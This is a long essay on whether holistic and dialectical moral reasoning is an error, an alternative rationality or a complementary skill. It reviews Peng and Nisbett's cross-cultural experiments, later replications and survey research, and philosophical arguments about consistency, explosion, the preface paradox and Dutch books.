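# Holistic and Dialectical Reasoning in Ethics: Errors, Alternative Rationalities or Complementary Skills

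## Three answers to one question about reasoning style

People who think carefully about moral questions reason in different ways. Some set aside who is involved and how the situation arose, look for the rule that applies, and reject whatever conflicts with it. Others consider the people and their history, and are willing to accept opposing considerations without rejecting either side. Psychologists have studied these differences since the decades after the Second World War, and philosophers since Aristotle have argued about the norms involved, especially whether everyone who reasons must avoid contradiction. The disagreement is partly about facts but mostly about value. Considering the whole situation and accepting its tensions might be a mistake, an equally good form of rationality, or a skill that a good moral judge needs alongside more abstract reasoning.

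### Mothers and daughters

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), the psychologists Peng and Nisbett gave this case to 32 Chinese and 34 white American graduate students in the natural sciences, all living in family housing at the University of Michigan. Mary, Phoebe and Julie each raised a daughter by a set of values, and each daughter, now grown, rejects many of them. How did it happen, and what should they do?

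Coders sorted the students' written answers. They classed an answer as dialectical if it addressed both sides and tried to reconcile them by compromise, for example by saying that the mothers and daughters had failed to understand each other. They classed answers that faulted one side as non-dialectical, such as the answer that mothers have to recognize their daughters' right to their own values. The coders judged 72% of the Chinese answers and 26% of the American ones dialectical. The groups also differed, though less sharply, on a second case, about three college students who felt that years of tests and grades had spoiled the fun of learning. About half of the Chinese answers to that case were dialectical, compared with 12% of the American ones.

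It is hard to say which answer about the mothers is better, because the case omits nearly all the relevant details, including what the values are. If Mary raised her daughter to keep promises and the daughter has stopped keeping them, meeting halfway seems to concede too much to the daughter. If Phoebe expects to choose her daughter's husband, it seems to concede too much to Phoebe. Peng and Nisbett also asked about causes and remedies at once, and a student could sensibly hold that both generations caused the quarrel but that the mothers should now give way. The coding scheme has no obvious place for that answer. The percentages therefore show how two groups of students tended to respond, not who responded well. Judging that would require a standard for good answers and some reason to think it applies to Chinese and American students alike.

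### Analytic, holistic, dialectical

The usual definitions of analytic and holistic reasoning come from *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001), which traces the difference back to ancient Greece and China. Analytic reasoning means attending to an object or claim apart from its setting, sorting it into categories and applying rules to it. It relies on decontextualization, or setting aside background knowledge, relationships and circumstances to reason about a problem's structure alone. Holistic reasoning means attending to the whole situation and explaining or judging a thing by its relations to the rest. Nisbett and colleagues illustrate the difference with early physics. Aristotle said that a stone falls because of a property of the stone, its "gravity", and that wood floats because of a property of the wood, its "levity". Ancient Chinese thinkers looked instead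 to the field of forces around an object, and they correctly explained the tides.

Dialectical reasoning means accepting that opposed claims may each hold some truth, and expecting things to change. Nisbett and colleagues count it as part of holistic thought, but a person can attend to context without reasoning dialectically, or reason dialectically without attending to context. A family judge may consider every circumstance of Mary's household and conclude that Mary is wholly to blame. Someone else may see merit on both sides of an abstract dispute about free will without caring about its setting. Evidence about one habit is therefore not automatically evidence about the other.

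In Mary's case, an analytic reasoner argues that adults may choose their own values and the daughter is an adult, so Mary should accept her choice. A holistic reasoner wants to know what else has happened between the two women and who else in the family the quarrel affects. A dialectical reasoner looks for what is right in each woman's complaint, and would not be surprised if both complaints softened once the daughter had children.

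### Three principles and three laws

Peng and Nisbett tried to state the assumptions behind the everyday Chinese version of this habit, which they call naive dialecticism. They admit that breaking it into principles is itself analytic and not much in its spirit. They contrast three principles with three laws that they take to underlie Western thought.

| Everyday Chinese dialectical thought | Western formal logic |
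|---|---|
| Change: reality is a process and does not stand still | Identity: everything is identical with itself |
| Contradiction: old and new, good and bad, strong and weak exist together in everything | Non-contradiction: a statement and its denial cannot both be true |
| Relatedness, or holism: nothing is isolated, and parts have meaning only in their relations to the whole | Excluded middle: of a statement and its denial, at least one is true |

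The principles on the left build on one another. Constant change makes contradiction unavoidable, and change and contradiction together make it pointless to study a part without its relations to other parts.

The laws on the right often pass for Aristotle's three laws, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Contradiction*, Aristotle did not rank identity with the other two as a first principle. Peng and Nisbett's formula for excluded middle also conflates it with non-contradiction, a common mistake that Suber explains in *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle*. Non-contradiction means that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, and excluded middle means that at least one of them must be. Both laws are needed to guarantee that exactly one is true.

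The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) quotes Aristotle as saying that the same thing cannot hold and fail to hold of the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. The last two conditions remove much of the apparent clash with dialectical reasoning. Peng and Nisbett remark that a student is in many ways not a student. Aristotle could agree, since a graduate student who teaches is a student in one respect and a teacher in another. He could also agree that what is strong now will be weak later.

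The distinction between contradictories and contraries gives a further reason to doubt that logic divides the two groups of students. Philosophers distinguish contradictories, such as "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting", from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. A dog cannot be both black and white all over, but it may be brown. "The mothers are entirely in the right" and "the daughters are entirely in the right" are contraries, so logic neither rules out faulting both sides nor requires picking one. The groups seem to differ in whether they expect one party to a quarrel to be right or each to have a point. Whether dialectical reasoners ever accept a contradiction that remains one under Aristotle's qualifications is a separate question.

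### What the everyday habit is not

Hegel and Marx also used the word "dialectical", but in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* (2016) describes three moments in Hegel's method. A concept at first seems fixed. It then turns into its opposite because it is one-sided. Finally, a new concept unites the two, cancelling them while preserving them within its own definition. In the textbook example, pure Being has no further content, so it turns out to be no different from Nothing. The concept of Becoming includes both, since to become is to pass from one into the other. Marx and Engels applied a similar pattern to history, where each synthesis leads to a new opposition.

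Peng and Nisbett argue that this Western tradition treats contradiction only as a stage to be overcome, whereas the everyday Chinese habit can accept both sides. Hegel is a doubtful example of the Western pattern, since he wrote that motion is an existing contradiction, and interpreters still disagree about whether he meant to reject the law of non-contradiction. De Boer notes in *Hegel's Account of Contradiction in the Science of Logic Reconsidered* that Marxists took him to support their belief in "real" contradictions in society. But on either reading, Hegel's opposed concepts give way to a richer one, while a student who proposes that Mary and her daughter meet halfway has not formed a new concept.

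Some psychologists think this means the student's answer should not be called dialectical. Veraksa, Basseches and Brandão (2022), in *Dialectical Thinking*, report that Ho, another researcher on Asian thought, criticises Peng and Nisbett for mistaking a liking for compromise for dialectical thinking. For Ho, a dialectical thinker uncovers hidden contradictions and works to resolve them, reaching a more complex understanding of the problem. Veraksa and colleagues largely agree, and they describe the Chinese habit as "dialogical relativism". Basseches has some standing here, since Peng and Nisbett took the case of the mothers from his earlier book on dialectical thinking in adults. By his standard, someone answering well would probably look for what the mothers' values had left out, and then for a way of living that made room for it. The criticism seems fair as a description of the highest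 form of dialectical thinking, but the everyday habit is still real, and it is what the cross-cultural experiments measure.

The habit also differs from vagueness or indecision. "The mothers and the daughters have failed to understand each other" is a definite claim, which would be false if the mothers had understood their daughters but disagreed with them, whereas a person who shrugs has said nothing that could be false. Tuominen and Kallio make a similar distinction in writing about adult thinking. They hold that maturity lies in integrating different perspectives, which does not mean accepting everyone's beliefs as true. Peng and Nisbett's coders could not make this distinction, because they looked for attention to both sides and an attempt at compromise, and a lazy answer could meet those criteria as easily as a thoughtful one.

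### How people reason and how they should

Writers in this literature tend to conflate three questions, one of which is how people actually reason. Experiments can answer that question, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture and Cognitive Science* (2011) cautions that differences between groups are often subtle and that instructions or priming can shift them.

Another question is how people think one should reason, which experiments can also study but which may have a different answer. Buchtel (2005), in *Rule-based vs. intuitive reasoning*, had Canadian undergraduates of European and East Asian descent read about business decisions made either by intuition or by following rules. In a scenario that both groups saw as highly social, they judged the intuitive decision-maker similarly. In another, the East Asian Canadians saw the situation as more social than the European Canadians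 did, and approved of intuition more. Buchtel suggests that the groups may share the norm that social situations call for something other than analysis, but differ over how many situations are social. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *You Should Really Think This Through*, likewise propose that people hold commitments about how decisions ought to be made and that these vary with the subject, with gut feeling seen as appropriate for choosing a romantic partner. Intuition is not the same as holistic reasoning, so these results bear on the styles only indirectly, but they do show that how people reason and how they think one should reason need separate study.

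No survey settles the remaining question of how one should reason. As is familiar from debates about moral relativism, the fact that societies disagree about right and wrong does not imply that there is no single true morality. Likewise, when two groups reason differently and each approves of its own way, one may be making a mistake, or neither may be.

Asking how people should reason about morality requires some idea of what the reasoning is supposed to reach. Here that goal is moral truth, defined broadly as whatever makes a moral judgment correct. Realists think that an independent order of facts does this, which constructivists deny. PhilPapers' *moral constructivism* summarizes the constructivist view as holding that a judgment is correct because a suitable procedure, normally an account of correct practical reasoning, would produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism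 in Metaethics* describes the view in terms of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Both camps can use the broad definition. They can agree that Mary might be wrong about what she owes her daughter and that thinking it over might correct her, so they can both ask which style of thinking corrects people more often.

Constructivists face a difficulty that realists don't. Realists treat a style of reasoning as a way to discover the answer, but for constructivists some style of reasoning is also part of the procedure that determines it. If that procedure requires from the start that all tensions be resolved, it rules out dialectical answers before anyone has compared them with the alternatives. A constructivist who wants a fair comparison has to argue for the procedure first.

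### The three views

According to the error view, holistic and dialectical reasoning depart from norms that bind everyone. To judge is to rule something out, and a person who accepts both a statement and its denial has ruled out nothing. Aristotle thought that anyone who asserts something has already accepted the law of non-contradiction, and Leibniz thought that everybody assumes it tacitly, because without it there would be no difference between truth and falsehood. One can try to extend the argument to context by arguing that if a circumstance has no bearing on a question, a verdict that changes with it is not a verdict on that question. On this view the norms come from judging itself rather than from Greek culture, so a culture that teaches people to ignore them teaches a mistake. A defender has to show that each norm is universal, which is more plausible for non-contradiction than for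 a rule against giving weight to family ties, and that actual holistic and dialectical answers break the norms. As far as one can tell, most of the Chinese students' answers about Mary did not break any of them.

Pluralists hold that different systems of reasoning can be equally good, with no common standard to rank them. They argue that any case for one system relies on a standard of good argument that belongs to one of the systems, and so assumes its conclusion. In a well-known precedent, Peter Winch's 1964 discussion of witchcraft beliefs among the Azande of central Africa, he argued that the Western attachment to bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, is a contingent fact about a culture and not a requirement on everyone. Pluralists have to show more than that people reason differently. They have to show that the systems lead to conflicting answers to the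 same question, which is unclear when one student is explaining how a quarrel arose and another is saying how to end it. They must also show that no test acceptable to both sides could rank the systems. That looks hard in Mary's case, since Chinese and American families presumably both care whether mother and daughter are still speaking a year later.

Peng and Nisbett lean toward the complementarity view, which holds that each style is a skill suited to some tasks and that good moral judgment needs both. They argue that the styles fail in different ways. Dialectical reasoners may take too much at face value and try to reconcile two positions even when the evidence for one is much weaker. People trained to argue may reject a true statement just because they can easily think of objections to it, and may overlook a compromise when the truth lies in between. If so, each style can catch some of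 the other's mistakes. Peng and Nisbett also report the psychologist Paul Baltes's suggestion that logical methods may be best for searching for facts and dialectical ones for negotiating complex social situations.

On the complementarity view, which way of thinking is better depends on the task. That answer fits any result unless its defenders say in advance which tasks suit which style, and measure success in a way that favors neither. They also have to show that moral questions contain both sorts of task. Mary's quarrel plausibly does. Whether she has any authority over a grown woman's values seems to call for a yes or a no, while how the two of them should live with the answer does not. The view is also less of a middle position than it sounds, because saying that a style suits a task assumes that good performance can be told from bad. On that point it agrees with the error view and disagrees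 with the pluralist.

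## How far people differ in reasoning style

How much people differ in their reasoning matters most to pluralists. Their view describes real people only if some use one system of reasoning and others use another, and if this difference holds across topics. If Chinese and American students disagree about mothers and daughters but reason alike about most other things, the simpler explanation is that they have different opinions about families. The error view requires much less, because a way of reasoning can be mistaken even if only a few people use it on a few occasions. The complementarity view requires reasoning to vary between people or between tasks, but the variation need not follow nationality.

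A pluralist could say that a system of reasoning might be perfectly good even if nobody used it. That position is coherent, but the cross-cultural experiments don't support it.

### Two findings that disagree

The case of the mothers was the third of Peng and Nisbett's five studies. The fifth comes closer to testing how people handle contradiction itself. 102 undergraduates at the University of Michigan and 136 at Beijing University read brief descriptions of research on five topics: family ties, smoking and weight, eating meat, releasing older prisoners, and global warming. Each topic had two findings that seemed to conflict. On family ties, a social psychologist found that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying social relationships, while a developmental psychologist found that adolescents with weaker family ties were generally more mature.

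Peng and Nisbett randomly assigned the students to three conditions. Students in the first two saw only one finding from each pair, and students in the third saw both. They rated how strongly they believed each finding they saw, from 1 to 9. Each student rated a finding only once, so the study compares students who saw it alone with students who saw it next to its rival. The ratings of findings seen alone also showed which one in each pair students found more plausible, and this was the same for the Chinese and American students on all five topics.

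Americans who saw two findings, one more plausible than the other, believed the more plausible one more than Americans who saw it alone. Their belief in the less plausible one did not change. Chinese students who saw both believed the less plausible finding more, and the more plausible one less, than those who saw only one. The increase among Americans had the weakest statistical support of these three changes, though it passed the usual threshold for significance.

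Peng and Nisbett think each group was following a rule of thumb. Americans assume that if two claims conflict, one must be right and the other wrong, while Chinese students assume that the truth lies somewhere between them. They call both responses mistakes. People should not believe a plausible claim more after seeing evidence against it, or an implausible claim more after seeing evidence for a more plausible rival.

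### When the responses are mistakes

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising degrees of belief, supports that verdict on one assumption. Call the two claims A and B, and suppose exactly one is true. A reader first gives A a probability of 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in its favor. Under the rule, the reader multiplies those odds by the strength of each new report, which is how many times likelier the report would be if A were true than if B were. Suppose one report favors A by 2 to 1, another favors B by 3 to 1, and the two are independent.

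- With only the report for A, the odds on A become 4 to 1, and belief in A rises to 80%.
- With only the report for B, the odds on A become 2 to 3, and belief in B rises to 60%.
- With both reports, the odds on A become 4 to 3, so belief in A is 57% and belief in B is 43%.

Anything that supports one of the two claims counts against the other, so someone who has read both reports should believe each claim less than someone who has read only the report supporting it. How much less depends on the numbers. By this standard, the Americans were wrong to raise their belief in A and to leave their belief in B unchanged. The Chinese students were right to lower their belief in A but wrong to raise their belief in B.

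Peng and Nisbett describe the opposing findings in their experiment as only "superficially incompatible", which they say left room for finding some truth in both. Both findings in a pair could be true. Teenagers may well mature faster with some distance from their parents, and adults may still be happier when they are close to theirs. The prison pair combines facts with recommendations, but the facts are compatible whatever one concludes about releasing older inmates. These inmates may be more likely to have committed severely violent crimes and also less likely to commit new ones.

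If both claims can be true, evidence for one may support the other. Suppose a reader suspects that family ties have different effects at different ages. She gives a 40% chance to both claims being true, 20% to A alone, 10% to B alone and 30% to neither. Suppose also the report supporting A is twice as likely if A is true as if it is false, and the report supporting B is three times as likely if B is true as if it is false. The table compares her with the first reader.

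| What the reader assumes | Belief in A: after its own report, then after both | Belief in B: after its own report, then after both |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is true | 80%, then 57% | 60%, then 43% |
| Both may be true, and each makes the other likelier | 75%, then 82% | 75%, then 79% |

The second reader is right to believe A more after seeing the opposing report, and also right to believe B more. But this does not fully vindicate the Chinese students. If each report bears only on its own claim, both beliefs should move in the same direction under Bayes's rule, up if the claims support each other and down if they compete. The Chinese students' average beliefs moved in opposite directions, which could be a real error or could come from averaging over five topics, only some of which had competing claims. So the experiment does not show that either group reasoned badly. By choosing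 findings that a dialectical reader could reconcile, Peng and Nisbett removed the main ground for calling the reconciliation a mistake.

### Strict contradictions

A fairer test of the error view would use statements that cannot be true together. Lee and Johnson-Laird (2006), in *Are There Cross-Cultural Differences in Reasoning?*, gave such problems to 20 students in Hong Kong and 20 at Princeton. In one problem, exactly one of two statements is true. The first is that a man is very patriotic, hot-blooded, or both. The second is that he is hot-blooded and joins the army. The students also learn that he is in fact hot-blooded and joins the army. They had to describe the man, or write "none" if no description was consistent.

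The right answer is "none", because a hot-blooded man joining the army would make both statements true, and the problem allows only one to be true. The Hong Kong students answered problems of this type correctly 15% of the time in Chinese and 23% in English, and the Princeton students 11%. Over the whole set of problems, which also included consistent descriptions that seem inconsistent, the two groups did not differ reliably.

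Twenty students in each group are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Dialectical reasoners might also notice contradictions and accept them, without being prone to missing them. But if a relaxed attitude to contradiction made people worse at spotting it, the Hong Kong students would probably have done worse, and there is no sign that they did.

In a second experiment, Lee and Johnson-Laird told students that a pilot who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, and that this pilot did not die, then asked them why not. A student could deduce that the pilot didn't fall without a parachute, or could use knowledge of the world to suggest that the plane was on the ground. On average, Hong Kong students gave the deductive answer to 1.57 of three such problems and Princeton students to 1.86, but the difference was not reliable. Students in both places deduced more often if they had just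 finished the logic problems.

Lee and Johnson-Laird distinguish the basic processes of reasoning, which should be hard to change, from strategies that people can easily pick up and drop. The effect of the logic problems suggests that whether people deduce or draw on experience is a matter of strategy. If so, differences in this choice only weakly support pluralism, since two people who switch strategies after an hour of practice hardly seem to have different systems of reasoning. Other evidence is also contested, including a report that Korean and American students differ in how much their beliefs sway their judgments of logic.

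### Topic and personal stake

Mercier (2011) makes the broadest criticism of Peng and Nisbett's experiments in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*. He is not neutral, because he defends the theory that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. If the theory is right, the basic skills of argument should exist everywhere, so a culture with little use for non-contradiction would be a serious problem for it.

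Some of Mercier's criticisms concern the choice of topics. Chinese students may have taken the mothers' side more seriously because they respect family values, and may have defended tests and grades because Chinese families put so much weight on school. Neither explanation involves contradiction. In another of Peng and Nisbett's studies, students chose between a logical and a dialectical argument, once against Aristotle's physics and once for the existence of God. On a scale from 0 to 4, Chinese students scored 2.22 for preferring the dialectical arguments and Americans 1.56. Mercier objects that two topics with so many cultural associations can't support a conclusion about reasoning in general. He adds that another result, a Chinese preference for proverbs that contain contradictions, has been hard to replicate.

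Mercier attributes the difference in how students rated conflicting research findings to how much they cared about the topics. People who are not much interested in a subject tend to rely on simple cues, such as the source's authority. Two psychologists seem equally authoritative, so an uninterested reader rates their findings about equally. An interested reader looks at the content and is more likely to prefer one. If the five topics mattered more to students in Michigan than to students in Beijing, that could explain much of the difference even if both groups treat contradiction the same way. Mercier cites preliminary experiments in which changing how interesting the topic was led Western students to answer in the "Chinese" way and Chinese students in the "Western" way. His explanation fits the Chinese results better than the American ones, because it is less clear why interest would make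 people who saw an objection to a claim believe it more than people who saw none.

Personal stake also seems to matter. Van der Henst, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, studied how Japanese and French participants responded when another person contradicted their view. Both groups showed the same bias toward their own position, although the cultural account predicts that the Japanese would look for a compromise more often. They suggest that people everywhere guard against being misled, and so give their own belief more weight than someone else's conflicting claim. People reading about two strangers' research have less of their own belief to defend.

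Mercier also disputes the claim, made by some scholars, that Chinese thinkers did not mind contradicting themselves, and he finds plenty who did mind. Mozi, the founder of the Mohist school, held that the two sides of a dispute cannot both be right. In a text from the third century BCE, a man selling shields and halberds claims that nothing can penetrate his shields and that his halberds can penetrate anything. When someone asks what would happen if he used one of his halberds on one of his shields, he has no answer. The modern Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, comes from this story and joins the words for spear and shield. Peng and Nisbett use the same word in the Chinese name for their principle of contradiction.

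### Later tests

Researchers disagree about how well the original findings have held up. According to *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of the first decade of work, a substantial body of research had replicated and extended the core finding. But in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested other interpretations of two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments, added a new experiment, and compared Chinese with French participants. The two groups behaved similarly overall, and the expected differences did not appear. The Western participants were French rather than American, but a theory about East and West should apply to both.

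Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a wider test, covering habits of thought that have little to do with contradiction. In *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, they repeated 12 tasks on which earlier researchers had reported differences between Americans and Chinese. In one task people decide whether a cow goes better with a chicken, which is also an animal, or with grass, which it eats. In others they look for changes in the foreground or background of a picture, judge the size of circles when surrounding circles make them look larger or smaller, or explain a criminal's motives after reading about the crime. Five tasks showed a robust difference between the two groups, and five showed none.

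Those results are mixed, as are those of smaller comparisons between Americans and Chinese. *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* found few of the expected differences among university students, but *Cognitive diversity in context* found national differences on three of four tasks among 240 children aged 3 to 12. The robust results are hard to dismiss, and some may reflect lasting differences in what people notice or how they group things. But if Americans and Chinese had two general systems of thought, we would expect the differences to appear more consistently. None of Cao and colleagues' tasks asks people to weigh opposing claims, so the results are mainly evidence about holistic reasoning and provide little evidence about dialectical reasoning.

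In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025) tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. The students looked at large figures made up of smaller ones and searched for simple shapes hidden in complex ones. The researchers used reaction times to estimate how readily each student took in the whole and how readily they took in the parts. The countries differed, but not in the way the theory predicts. In a summary for the University of the Philippines (2026), *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking*, the researchers add that the Filipino students performed much like the Slovakian ones.

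Lacko and colleagues' study is a weak test of the contrast between East Asia and the West, because Taiwan was the only East Asian place in the sample. It is a better test of whether the theory applies around the world. Finding a hidden triangle is also very different from moral reasoning, such as deciding what a mother owes her daughter. However, in an exploratory analysis that bears on the complementarity view, they found no group of students with a strong preference for one style and a low preference for the other. We would expect to see such a group if people tended to have one skill at the expense of the other.

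### Brazil

Brazil does not fit well into the division between East and West. It is a Western country with no Confucian tradition, but Brazilians, like East Asians, are collectivistic, giving the group more weight relative to the individual. In the five studies of *Beyond East and West*, Brazilians were always more holistic than Americans and sometimes more holistic than Chinese participants. They also differed from the Chinese in other ways, such as being especially optimistic about the future.

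Brazilians seem to have come to holistic thought by a route other than Chinese philosophy, which counts against tracing it to that philosophy alone. Collectivism is the obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't also explain dialectical reasoning. In self-report studies, which have found the most consistent regional pattern, East Asia scores highest on dialectical thinking and several Latin American countries score near the bottom.

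### What people say about themselves

That pattern comes from *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (Spencer-Rodgers, Major-Siciliano and colleagues, 2026), which combined 139 studies with 23,629 participants in 28 countries, all using the Dialectical Self Scale questionnaire. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest. Many English-speaking countries were near the middle, and Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia were among the lower scorers. If Brazilians score like their neighbors, they are holistic without being especially dialectical, which would be further evidence that the two habits are separate.

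*East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports that the scores were unrelated to collectivism, were higher in countries with Buddhist traditions and a history of rice farming, and had changed little in two decades. The exact ranking is unreliable because many countries contributed only one or a few studies and most participants were students in cities. The high scores in East Asia seem more reliable because they appear in five places with different political systems and levels of wealth.

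The questionnaire finds a stable difference where experiments on reasoning and perception find little, partly because of what its items cover. The full version has 32 items in three parts, which *Of Mice and Culture* describes as covering comfort with contradictory views of oneself, change in one's beliefs, and change in one's behavior across situations. One item, which appears in *Reducing Negative Attitudes Toward Immigrants in Russia and Taiwan*, reads: "I often change the way I am, depending on who I am with." A strict logician who is formal at work and silly with her children could agree with this because of her manners, so her answer would tell us almost nothing about how she handles two conflicting reports.

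With more than 23,000 people, researchers can reliably measure even modest differences between countries' averages. But Spencer-Rodgers stresses, in UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*, that people differ widely within every culture. Suppose two countries' averages were half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would outscore one from the lower-scoring country only about 64% of the time. An experiment with 20 or 30 people in each group could easily miss a difference of that size.

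Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, have some evidence that people who call themselves dialectical do not reason differently from others, at least when explaining behavior. In three studies in China, dialectical self-description was not significantly correlated with how people explained what others did. In the third, with 258 participants, the correlation with explaining behavior by a person's own character was .07, whereas a link between dialectical and holistic thought would predict a clearly negative one. The short version of the scale they used was not very reliable (.52, where 1 would be perfect), and low reliability hides part of any real relationship, but correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about .10. Wang and colleagues also argue that different situations can activate different cultural habits in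 the same person. If so, someone could give steady answers to a questionnaire about what she is generally like while her performance on particular tasks varied.

People's answers about themselves may also reflect what they regard as a sensible way to be. Mercier describes an experiment by Briley, Morris and Simonson that fits this idea. Participants chose among three products, two of them very good in one respect and poor in another, and the third a compromise. Americans and people from Hong Kong made similar choices until the experimenters asked for reasons. Then the Americans moved toward the extreme options and the Hong Kong participants toward the compromise, and the reasons they gave accounted for the difference. The experiment was about shopping and still needs to be tried with moral choices, but it suggests that the groups differ mainly in what they count as a good justification. The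 greater approval of intuitive decision-makers in East Asia suggests the same. For a pluralist, this could be stronger evidence than any difference in perception, because pluralists say that standards of justification cannot be ranked. She would still have to show that the two standards conflict, since someone who prefers a compromise between two products may reject a contradiction as firmly as anyone else.

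## Consistency as a universal norm

Defenders of the error view need norms that bind everyone who reasons, and consistency is their best candidate. But philosophers use "consistency" and its near-synonym "coherence" for at least four demands, and a person can meet some of them while failing others:

- Her beliefs can all be true together.
- Her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.
- Her preferences do not run in a circle, from A over B and B over C back to C over A.
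- She gives like verdicts on like moral cases.

Only the demand on beliefs is consistency in the strict sense. Each demand has its own supporting argument and its own weak points.

### Beliefs that can all be true

One argument for consistent beliefs starts from what people want beliefs for:

1. In forming beliefs, people aim to represent the world accurately.
2. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, at least one of them is false.
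3. So a person with inconsistent beliefs has missed that aim, and she can know this without checking any facts.
4. So people ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* pairs this rule with another, that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. Together the two rules make contradiction look catastrophic, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement whatsoever. Logicians call this explosion, and the proof takes two steps from a pair of contradictory assumptions:

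1. Mary is to blame. (Assumption)
2. Mary is not to blame. (Assumption)
3. Either Mary is to blame or the moon is made of cheese. (From 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (From 2 and 3, because one part of 3 must be true and 2 rules out the part about Mary.)

Any other sentence could replace the one about the moon. Some logicians reject one of the proof's steps and work with logics in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. But even in classical logic the proof is less alarming than it looks, since nobody who noticed that her beliefs implied that the moon is made of cheese would start believing it.

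In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) explains why someone with contradictory beliefs would be right not to believe everything they imply. Logic concerns which statements follow from which, whereas reasoning is a way of changing one's mind, which includes giving beliefs up. If someone's beliefs imply an absurdity, she should usually drop one of them. If they imply something true but trivial, she has no reason to clutter her memory with it. So the rule that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply is false as it stands. Without that rule, the fact that a contradiction implies every statement (explosion) doesn't oblige anyone to believe anything.

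Harman also thinks the rule against inconsistency has exceptions. He argues that someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs, but sees no easy repair and has no time to look for the best one, should sometimes accept the contradiction and try to keep it isolated. He thinks most people should treat paradoxical arguments this way. This sounds a little like the everyday Chinese habit that Peng and Nisbett describe, but Harman recommends it because people can lack time or ability, not because he expects reality to contain contradictions.

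The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is a harder problem because one person holds the conflicting beliefs at the same time. An author has researched her book carefully and believes every claim in it. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she has good evidence for each of them and would gain nothing by dropping one at random.

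A common reply is to replace outright belief with degrees of belief. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99% sure of each. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She should then be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake, which is consistent with her confidence in each claim. Harman doubts that this helps real people. The memory and computation needed to reason with probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of claims, so finite minds have to believe most things outright.

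Another reply keeps all-or-nothing belief but weakens the rule. The philosopher John MacFarlane has sorted possible rules connecting logic to belief into 18 types. They differ in whether they give an obligation, a permission or only a reason, in whether they concern believing or not disbelieving, and in how much of the rule the "ought" governs. One of the weaker rules gives people a reason not to believe a set of premises while disbelieving what follows from them. A person can comply by giving up a premise, which answers Harman's point about changing one's mind, and she need not add trivial beliefs. The preface writer has this reason too, but her evidence outweighs it.

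So the ban on inconsistent beliefs seems to be a strong default with exceptions. The exceptions don't cover someone who believes both that Mary is to blame and, in the same sense, that she is not. Each of the author's 301 beliefs is very probably true, even though they cannot all be true. But standard probability theory implies that a statement and its denial cannot both be probable.

### A loss whatever happens

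The usual argument for that theory as a norm is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim A and also 60% sure of not-A would accept such a set if they bet according to those beliefs.

1. If she is 60% sure of a claim, she should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true.
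2. So she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on A and another 60 cents for a bet on not-A.
3. Exactly one of these bets will pay. She spends $1.20, gets back $1 and loses 20 cents.
4. Degrees of belief that make a certain loss look fair are irrational.

| | Bet on A | Bet on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents | loses 20 cents |
| A is false | loses 60 cents | gains 40 cents | loses 20 cents |

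The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse: given some limits on the bets allowed, nobody whose degrees of belief obey the rules is open to a Dutch book. The argument needs both results, because obeying the rules would bring no advantage if everyone were equally exposed.

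One objection is that she can refuse to bet. Another is that her opinions also expose her to a certain gain. If she sells both bets at 60 cents instead of buying them, she collects $1.20 and pays out $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to support breaking the rules just as well as the Dutch book supports obeying them. Hájek answers that a sensible person accepts bets she considers better than fair, as well as fair ones. Someone with orderly opinions would therefore also take the certain gain if a bookmaker offered it, and would differ from her only in avoiding the certain loss.

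The objection that she could refuse to bet no longer works if the bets only reveal a fault she already has. Owning both bets is the same as owning a dollar, but she values that dollar at $1.20 when someone describes it as two bets and at $1 when someone hands it to her. Ramsey thought of this fault as a kind of inconsistency, and on this reading she has it even if she never bets.

None of this makes it irrational to see merit on both sides of a quarrel. Someone can consistently be 60% sure that Mary has a point and 60% sure that her daughter does. But someone who is 60% sure that Mary is entirely right can consistently be at most 40% sure that her daughter is.

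### Preferences that run in a circle

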